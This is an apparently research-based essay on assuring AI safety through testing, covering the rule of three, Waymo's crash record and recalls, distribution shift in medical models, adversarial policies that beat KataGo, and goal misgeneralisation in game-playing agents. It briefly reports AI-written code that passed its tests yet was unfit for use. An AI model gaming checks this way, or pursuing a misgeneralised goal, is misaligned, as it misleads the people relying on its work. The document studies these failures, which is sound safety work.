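Suppose a system passes *n* tests without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since it may have been lucky. If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

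(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is at most about one in 1,000. A system with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

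Testing for rare, serious failures takes a very large amount of testing. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no worse than human drivers. At a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

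The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the system stays the same. A thousand laps of one quiet block are less informative than a thousand trips across a city, and a software update, strictly speaking, creates a new system with no test record.

The tests must also contain the same mix of uses as real life. The overall failure rate is an average,

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

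where *w*ᵢ is the share of uses of kind *i* and *p*ᵢ is the failure rate for that kind. A clean record limits this average only for the shares that the testers used. For one kind of use on its own, the bound is 3/*n*ᵢ, where *n*ᵢ is the number of tests of that kind. If *n*ᵢ is zero, there is no bound.

For example, suppose testers ask a chatbot 30,000 questions and find no dangerous answers. The bound on the failure rate for this mix of questions is one in 10,000. But if only 30 of the questions were about drug doses, the bound for dosing questions is about one in ten. If a hospital adopts the chatbot and half the questions asked there are about doses, the tests can't rule out a failure rate of about 5 per cent, 500 times the original bound.

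A chess program has only one kind of use, so all of its tests help bound the same failure rate. Testing gives a weaker guarantee for a single-purpose system in a changeable setting, because conditions may shift afterwards. Nobody can list all the kinds of use for an open-ended model in advance, and users change the mix whenever they think of something new to ask.

The 5 per cent in the example is the highest rate consistent with the tests, and the true rate may be far lower. A model that answers thousands of other medical questions correctly probably knows something about doses. But this is an assumption about how the model generalises, and the rule of three does not support it.

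Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, find that many safety tests of language models rely on assumptions of this kind. These tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. In one, the model is a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose it to something potentially lethal. Anyone who treats the answer as evidence of safety assumes, first, that the model would behave similarly across real situations and, second, that it would do so when software connects it to tools and lets it act as an agent. A real agent might have to infer a danger from many emails, chat messages and files, none of which states the relevant fact. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard their case against the second assumption as preliminary and say that whether it is true is still an open empirical question.

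### Waymo's crash record

The strongest field evidence for a specialised system comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
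|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US law requires, and the human figures from police records and state estimates of miles driven. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo's analysts weight the human rate towards the areas where the taxis drive most. They count vehicles in crashes for both groups, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting vehicles for one group but crashes for the other would distort the comparison. They also raise the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. They don't make this correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer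 than they are.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. The company releases its mileage and crash report identifiers, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

The data on serious crashes are thin but still persuasive. A 95 per cent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three failures instead of none, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 7.8/*n*, or roughly 0.03 per million miles, which is still about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it can't settle their question because the serious-crash data combine deaths with serious injuries and the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

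An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS presumably included milder crashes, since its rate for Waymo is higher than Waymo's own rate for injuries. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than human crash data. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but the definitions would have to be badly mismatched to produce a threefold difference.

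Waymo's safety record covers a limited set of driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo's analysts couldn't adjust for time of day. The human average also includes drunk drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The result therefore compares Waymo's cars with current human drivers only for ordinary city driving within the domain Waymo chose. It doesn't show whether a car controlled by a more general AI would crash more or less often.

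### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo had more trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 taxis because their software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. In a separate incident, a taxi tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

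California banned Waymo from its freeways, effective 11 November, because its cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

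By the end of November Waymo had issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways until Waymo was confident they could handle such closures.

These failures are consistent with the crash figures, because the human benchmark covers surface streets. A driver's record on one kind of road sets no limit on the failure rate on another, even though the task is still driving. The danger also would not have appeared in crash counts, since nobody was hurt. A car that enters a lane where people are working is hazardous before it hits anyone, and hazard analysis is supposed to catch such cases before they show up in the statistics.

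The response shows an advantage of a defined domain. California and Waymo could withdraw freeway driving and keep the taxis running on city streets, where the evidence was good. A hospital that wanted to withdraw only the unsafe uses of a general-purpose chatbot would first have to decide which uses were unsafe, then find a way to recognise them in free text.

### Modules and permissions

Engineers can also contain a narrow component by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its job. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that an AI model in use should typically have access to its input data and computing hardware, but not to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. If the model has a flaw, the damage cannot extend beyond what its permissions allow.

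Engineers can apply least privilege to a general model as well as a narrow one, by withholding tools. But they have to know what the job is before deciding which permissions it needs, and this is much easier for a component that reads postcodes than for an assistant that may have to book flights and edit spreadsheets.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a component with few permissions can still be dangerous if other parts of the system, or people, accept its output without checking. A language model that can only write text may spread a malicious message if another program automatically sends its replies as emails. The voice-recognition software in the UK visa case caused harm in a similar way, because people acted on its results.

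They also favour modularity, which means dividing a complex system into specialised parts that engineers can build and test separately. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly, and software worldwide now relies on it. Engineers can also run several implementations of the same module, so that one can take over if another fails.

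But checking each part alone will not reveal accidents caused by how the parts interact, which Perrow describes in his theory of normal accidents. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, see this risk in robots that use one module to plan and another to control movement. If the modules represent the world differently or fall out of sync, the robot may do something dangerous that neither module would do by itself.

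SHA-256 is also an unusually favourable case because its designers could define the correct output exactly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully specify translation, email drafting or content recommendation, even though a narrow system might do only one of these tasks. They also warn against too much specialisation, using the biological term "hypertelia", which means growth that becomes a burden, such as antlers too heavy for the deer. A tool that fits one setting too closely may fail in any other.

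Several of their other arguments concern attackers. They argue that models with more parameters leak private data more easily and are easier to corrupt with planted training examples, and that models which accept longer inputs give attackers more opportunity to manipulate them. These are security problems and add little to the case about accidents. They also argue that general models need large, mixed collections of data from the web, where harmful material is harder to find and remove. This point also applies to accidents, because unintentional errors in that data are presumably hard to find too.

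### The curse of flexibility

Software isn't limited by the strength of materials as physical machines are, so developers can keep adding functions, and they can respond to failures by adding more code instead of reconsidering the design. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility". In her view, the limit is now how much people can understand, and the worst problems come when nobody knows what the software should do or should never do.

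Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls generative AI the "epitome" of this curse. Its developers cannot explain how the models work inside, and companies build products on them for settings the developers know little about. Dobbe thinks most serious software problems arise from this distance between programmers and the people who understand the setting. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings need simpler models or other solutions.

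Part of this argument applies to narrow systems too. The neural network that a driverless car uses to recognise pedestrians is also very hard to interpret, even though it has only one job. The difference is that engineers can say fairly clearly what it should recognise, even if they can't trace how it does so.

Dobbe also holds that safety is a property of the whole system and that an unreliable component need not make the system unsafe. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation copes because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose model could be part of a safe system if people designed the rest of it to catch the model's mistakes. His argument therefore supports caution about general models in critical roles, but the word "oxymoron" is too strong.

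### Whether specialists make fewer mistakes

A system that is easier to check may still make more mistakes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that Stein's paradox offers a statistical argument for generality. Suppose an analyst has to estimate three or more separate quantities from noisy measurements, such as average recovery times at several hospitals. The analyst can pool the data in a way that gives a lower total squared error, on average, than estimating each quantity from its own data, whatever the true values are.

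In the best-known version, there are *k* measurements, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, each with a noise variance of 1. The analyst multiplies all of them by the same factor:

1 − (*k* − 2) / (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₖ²).

If the measurements are 1, 1, 1 and 3, the squares add up to 12 and the factor is 1 − 2/12, or five sixths. The estimates become 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 and 2.5. Each estimate now depends on all the data, because every measurement affects the factor.

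El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may partly explain why AI models improve when they learn from many kinds of data at once. Recommendation systems, for example, predict one person's tastes better by also learning from people with similar tastes.

Defenders of narrow systems reply that a pooled method may need far more computing power, and that it is safe only if its data are, whereas real datasets contain private information and material planted by attackers. These are fair points about computing power and security, but they don't show that narrow systems make fewer accidental errors on clean data.

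A better reply for preventing accidents is that Stein's result covers only the total error. In the example, pooling moves the largest measurement from 3 to 2.5. If the true value is 3, that estimate has become worse, even though the method reduces total error on average. Similarly, a model that learns many tasks together could improve overall while getting worse at an unusual one, which may be where a mistake does the most harm. Finding out whether this happens in a given model requires testing it on the unusual task.

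### Losing the standard of accuracy

Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose models in policing remove the fixed standard that made narrow tools measurable. A face-matching tool is either right or wrong about a pair of photographs, but there are many acceptable ways to summarise a witness statement. A summary can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by leaving out an important detail. A supervisor may then rely on what looked like routine paperwork to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection.

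Even when a task has automatic checks, work that passes them may not be usable. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which AI models wrote code that passed its tests but was often still unfit for use.

They also doubt that human review can make up for the missing standard. An officer can combine a risk score with knowledge the software lacks, but can properly check a finished analysis only by working through the evidence again, which is the work the model was supposed to save. This seems right for long analyses, but less so for a summary of a short document, where checking a few claims against the original may be quick.

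Testers can measure a general-purpose model's accuracy on a fixed task if they know the correct answers. Relins and Birks would treat any tool that uses such a model as general-purpose, however narrow its task appears, but this is too strict for measuring accuracy. If a police force uses a language model only to sort reports into five categories, it can compare the results with correct labels, calculate an error rate and apply the rule of three, as it would for any other classifier. The force would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and would still need to prevent staff from using it for anything else.

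### Losing the list of hazards

Sinha and colleagues describe a different problem with generalist robots, which are meant to take instructions in ordinary language and do many household or industrial jobs. It is hard to list everything such a robot must avoid while doing a task, even when it is clear whether the task, such as cooking a meal, has been done.

In traditional robot safety, engineers define a set of unsafe physical states, such as a collision, a fall or too much force on a person, and design the robot to avoid them. This compact definition has allowed them to develop mathematical methods that give strong assurances of safety for drones, driverless vehicles and other machines.

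A household robot also needs what Sinha and colleagues call semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. It should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, leave a blanket on a heater or mix bleach with ammonia while cleaning. Handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old is dangerous, although the robot's movement may be almost the same as when it safely hands one to an adult. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. Engineers cannot draw a fault tree for a hazard they haven't thought of, so hazard analysis for such a robot is incomplete from the start.

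Common safeguards are also harder to build for a generalist robot. Many systems are designed to detect when an input is unlike their training data and then stop or ask for help. If a robot's model learned from much of the internet, it is unclear which inputs would count as unlike its training data. An automatic monitor would need to assess nearly as many situations as the robot handles, so it might have to be a generalist too.

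However, the distinction between physical and semantic safety doesn't match the one between narrow and general systems. Sinha and colleagues describe the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum, and Waymo's recent failures involved both. The taxis are very good at avoiding collisions, but they also need to know what a row of cones or an officer's raised hand means. Even a car that only drives needs some of this wider knowledge, and more general training might help it understand why a lane is closed.

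## When conditions of use differ from training

A clean test record doesn't show how often a system will fail in conditions the tests left out, as Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes showed. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. This can happen even when the task is fixed, because patients, scanners and roads can change.

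### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* be the input and *y* the correct answer. For software that reads chest X-rays, *x* is the image and *y* is whether the patient has pneumonia. Conditions can change in three ways:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A hospital might buy a scanner that produces grainier images.
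- Label shift: the mix of answers, *p*(*y*), changes, but each kind of case looks the same as before. Pneumonia might become more common in winter without looking any different on an X-ray.
- Concept shift: the link between input and answer, *p*(*y* | *x*), changes. A hospital might start to count a faint shadow as pneumonia, so that the same image now has a different correct answer.

Real changes usually combine these shifts, but the distinction matters for monitoring because each is detected differently. Staff can detect covariate shift by comparing new images with old ones, without knowing any diagnoses. Label shift tends to change the number of alarms. Concept shift may leave both the images and the alarms unchanged, so staff discover it only by checking the software's answers against fresh diagnoses.

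### The same detector where disease is rarer

Label shift can make a detector's alarms nearly useless even though the detector has not changed. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of people who don't (its specificity). A clinic tests it on patients of whom 10 per cent are ill, and a screening programme then adopts it for a population where only 1 per cent are ill.

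| Per 1,000 people | 10% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 10 |
| Ill people flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |

If π is the share of people who are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)).

As π shrinks, false alarms make up nearly all the alarms, because almost everyone is healthy and the detector still goes off for 5 per cent of healthy people.

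The detector's overall error rate falls from 5.5 per cent of people to 5.05 per cent, so a programme that tracked only overall accuracy would not detect the problem. But when more than five in six alarms are false, staff may start to ignore them and miss a true one.

### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a system can do when it moves from its training conditions, S, to new conditions, T. If *h* is the rule that the system has learned for sorting inputs into two classes, then

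error in T ≤ error in S + ½*d*(S, T) + λ.

Error in S is how often the rule is wrong on fresh data from the training conditions, which is what ordinary testing measures.

The distance *d* depends on the set of rules that the system could have learned. Any two of these rules may disagree more often in one of S and T than in the other, and *d* is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates. These disagreements matter because training data can't separate two rules that agree on all of it, and if those rules disagree in use, at least one of them must be wrong. Developers can estimate *d* without knowing any correct answers in T. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty from estimating *d* on a limited sample.

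The last term, λ, measures how well one rule can fit both sets of conditions. It is the lowest sum of errors in S and T that any single available rule can achieve.

A spam filter illustrates λ. Suppose two people receive the same kinds of email, and a tenth of it is newsletters, which the first person wants and the second considers spam. A filter that works perfectly for the first person misclassifies 10 per cent of the second person's mail. The error in S and the distance are both zero, but λ is 10 per cent, because any filter misclassifies each newsletter for one of them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that a distance of zero may not be enough.

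The theorem depends on λ, which nobody can measure without correct answers from the new conditions. Developers who lack those answers have to assume that λ is small. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, and the real error may be far lower. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that progress depends on restricting how training conditions and conditions of use can differ. An operational design domain is one such restriction, provided the operator enforces it.

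The theorem also gives no general reason to prefer narrow or broad systems. If developers choose a more flexible model, which can learn a larger set of rules, λ falls or stays the same, because the best rule in the larger set is at least as good. But the distance rises or stays the same, because more pairs of rules might disagree. Experiments are needed to determine which effect matters more.

### Sepsis alerts

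Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, because patients' later records show whether a prediction was right. The Epic Sepsis Model's only task is to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but an outside test in 2021, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight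 flagged patients had sepsis.

Some of this gap came from a difference in definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but considers its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, imprecise. Accuracy also seems to depend on the hospital. Outside tests of the same model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

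In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its live predictions for 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had already tuned it. For each health system, they set the alert threshold at the score that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

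| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert score | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7 and 14 per cent of its alarms were right. But the differences between hospitals are still large. Michigan had the least reliable alarms, even though sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth and, other things being equal, alarms are less reliable where a condition is rarer. This was because the model wrongly flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis at Michigan, compared with 4 per cent at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections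 that patients already have when they arrive than the more complicated cases that develop in hospital, which are more common at specialist centres such as Michigan's.

Copying an alert-score threshold from elsewhere is risky. In Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60 per cent of cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

Using a model can also change the data later used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. The prediction would then look correct partly because the model had made it. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. They didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives or whether missed cases led to deaths, so the study is evidence about errors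 and not directly about accidents.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how a model can score well for the wrong reason. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images.

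A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure was less impressive than it looked, because ranking patients only by which hospital they came from, without using the X-ray, scored 0.861.

When the team trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, it correctly classified more than 99.9 per cent of images from each of the two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which appears in the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough on their own to identify the hospital.

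To test whether this ability caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5 per cent at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise at the original hospitals is clear and did not come from reading lungs better.

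A model trained and used at a single hospital can carry a similar risk, as Zech and colleagues found. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common among the ward patients, at 41 per cent compared with 33 per cent. Conditions at one institution can also change over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second, mostly later set from the same institution. They also investigated whether the way they had divided the first set might explain some of the gap.

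The pneumonia study also shows how loose Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound on error can be. If a network can separate two hospitals almost perfectly, half the distance between them is close to 1, so the theorem allows an error rate of nearly 100 per cent. But a detector trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, which is a real loss but far from total failure.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

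In the pneumonia study, a shortcut improved performance on the training data. Models can also go wrong when a good rule and a bad one fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere.

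Researchers trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies had the same design and data, and differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point for the last stage of training. They performed about equally well on the usual test images. On photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, their scores varied more than the smaller number of images could easily explain. A detailed comparison of two copies found that their probabilities were about equally reliable for the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed in reliability for the unfamiliar one.

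These copies illustrate the distance term in the theorem, since they agree in training conditions and disagree in use. They also weaken the case for testing a narrow system. A developer may run thousands of tests, confirm a low error rate, and still have picked one copy at random from a group in which some would fail at the next clinic. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model on deliberately changed inputs, such as images from another camera. A fixed task helps because engineers can list the cameras that clinics use, but they can only test for changes they think of.

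### A game with fixed rules

Conditions of use can differ from training even in Go, where the rules are fixed and the strongest programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in more than 97 per cent of games while it played at superhuman strength. These opponents lose to amateurs, but they beat KataGo by luring it into letting them surround and capture a large ring of its stones. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

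KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had rarely seen positions like these. A game-playing program's conditions of use include its opponent, so an unfamiliar opponent is a distribution shift.

The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The program then never lost to the original attacker, but it lost 92 per cent of games to a slightly adjusted one. After nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power won 81 per cent of its games. Changing the type of network didn't help either. Human amateurs easily learn to handle these rings of stones, but the programs didn't learn a general defence even from many examples.

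Since the attackers searched for the flaw on purpose, their win rates don't indicate how often a system would fail by accident. Most opponents are trying to play well and would rarely create such positions. The studies do show that a system with one task, fixed rules and an outstanding average record can still have large gaps in competence, and that ordinary use may not reveal them. The assumption of stable conditions is therefore weaker for games than it first appears, even if a lost game harms nobody.

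### Goal misgeneralisation

The systems described so far became less accurate in new conditions. A system that takes actions can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

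The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned points only for reaching the coin. But in training, "go to the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This is another example of underspecification, with two possible goals instead of two ways of reading an image.

In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned points. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the team made keys plentiful, the agents still tended to gather all of them before opening the remaining chests.

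An agent can cause the shift in conditions itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned points for apples, lost points if monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters with its shields but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

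Both teams argue that this kind of failure can be worse than incompetence. Shah and colleagues tested an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, so it would have scored better by doing nothing. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it merely got stuck.

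Better generalisation may not make systems safer, though people usually hope it will. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are worth achieving. If the second model is wrong, improving the first can increase the harm, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

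The word "goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything. Most of the experiments used simple games, so they don't show how common the problem is in commercial products. But each agent had only one game to play, so narrow training doesn't prevent the problem. Narrowness may still limit the damage, since a less capable agent can do less with a mistaken goal.

More varied training often helps if it varies the right thing. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout and obstacles, which made the agent skilful but didn't teach it to seek the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. Developers can also change the training objective. Most methods maximise average reward, so rare kinds of level have little influence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises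 the largest gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralisation. In simple grid worlds it made agents more robust, although the available methods didn't always find the ideal behaviour.

### What broad training adds

If the right variety in training protects against shift, a model trained on a very wide range of data should have an advantage. That data includes blurred photographs, odd angles and unusual wording, so fewer inputs are new to the model. This is the best argument for generality as a safety measure, and experiments partly support it.

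A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that better models tend to do better everywhere. Researchers therefore plot many models' accuracy on a standard test against their accuracy on shifted data. The points often lie close to a line, so standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy fairly well. A model's effective robustness is how far it sits above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from the standard test.

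The best-known early result came from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and released in 2021. CLIP was about 76 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the same as a conventional network trained on ImageNet itself. It scored about 72 per cent on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, while the conventional network scored about 33. Because the two were equally accurate on the standard test, most of that 40-point gap counts as effective robustness.

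D'Amour and colleagues also compared ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, with BiT, a larger and more broadly trained network that first learned from about 300 million images.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76% | 86% |
| Heavy pixelation | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy loss of contrast | 9% | 46% |
| Heavy motion blur | 10% | 52% |
| ObjectNet | 26% | 52% |

BiT does better in every row, and for a camera that may get dirty or shake, the difference could prevent accidents. These figures don't isolate the effect of breadth, though, because BiT is also larger and better on ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues note that in several studies, the robustness gains from larger models and more data closely matched the gains on standard tests. That would mean little effective robustness and make CLIP's result more of an exception.

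In medicine, broad initial training hasn't been enough to prevent these failures. The pneumonia detectors and the retinal models were both trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs before medical images, yet the pneumonia detectors still relied on differences between hospitals, and the retinal models still diverged on images from an unfamiliar camera. This is weak evidence about current general-purpose models, because ImageNet is small and far from radiology by their standards. It does show that training on everyday photographs doesn't automatically teach a network which features of a scan matter.

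The network trained on data from both hospitals had the largest drop in performance when tested in Indiana, but it may still have been the best of the three there, with an AUC of 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained at one hospital. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 39 cases. If it is right, the broader model was more accurate on unfamiliar patients, even though its earlier test results overstated that accuracy by more.

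The 2026 sepsis results support a different remedy, fitting a model more closely to its setting. Epic's first version was a single model for every hospital, and the locally tuned second version did better at all four sites. Epic also changed the type of model and tried to fix earlier flaws in its method, so the improvement can't all be attributed to local tuning. Wong and colleagues didn't test the second version without it. Local tuning also has to be repeated when the patients or the hospital's practices change, while a broadly trained model might handle some of those changes without being retuned.

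The same trade-off probably applies to driving. Broad training should help most with recognising things that look unusual, such as a pedestrian in fancy dress or a sign half covered by snow. It helps less with local rules, since a model can recognise every cone in the road and still fail to identify which lane the workers have closed.

When broad models fail, the failure can be harder to notice. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 9 per cent of ordinary photographs of the objects that appear in ObjectNet, and on about 25 per cent of the images in ObjectNet itself. Copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, but ResNet-50 gets three-quarters of those images wrong, so users are unlikely to trust it. BiT is generally good, and a user who sees only one copy cannot tell which of its answers depended on chance. Comparing several copies would expose many of these answers,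 but not the errors that all the copies share.

Language models have the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model that learned from books and Wikipedia, to judge how similar two sentences are. All were about equally good at the task. But the correlation between their judgements about occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some relied on gender far more than others. A buyer could not have told from an overall accuracy score which version they had.

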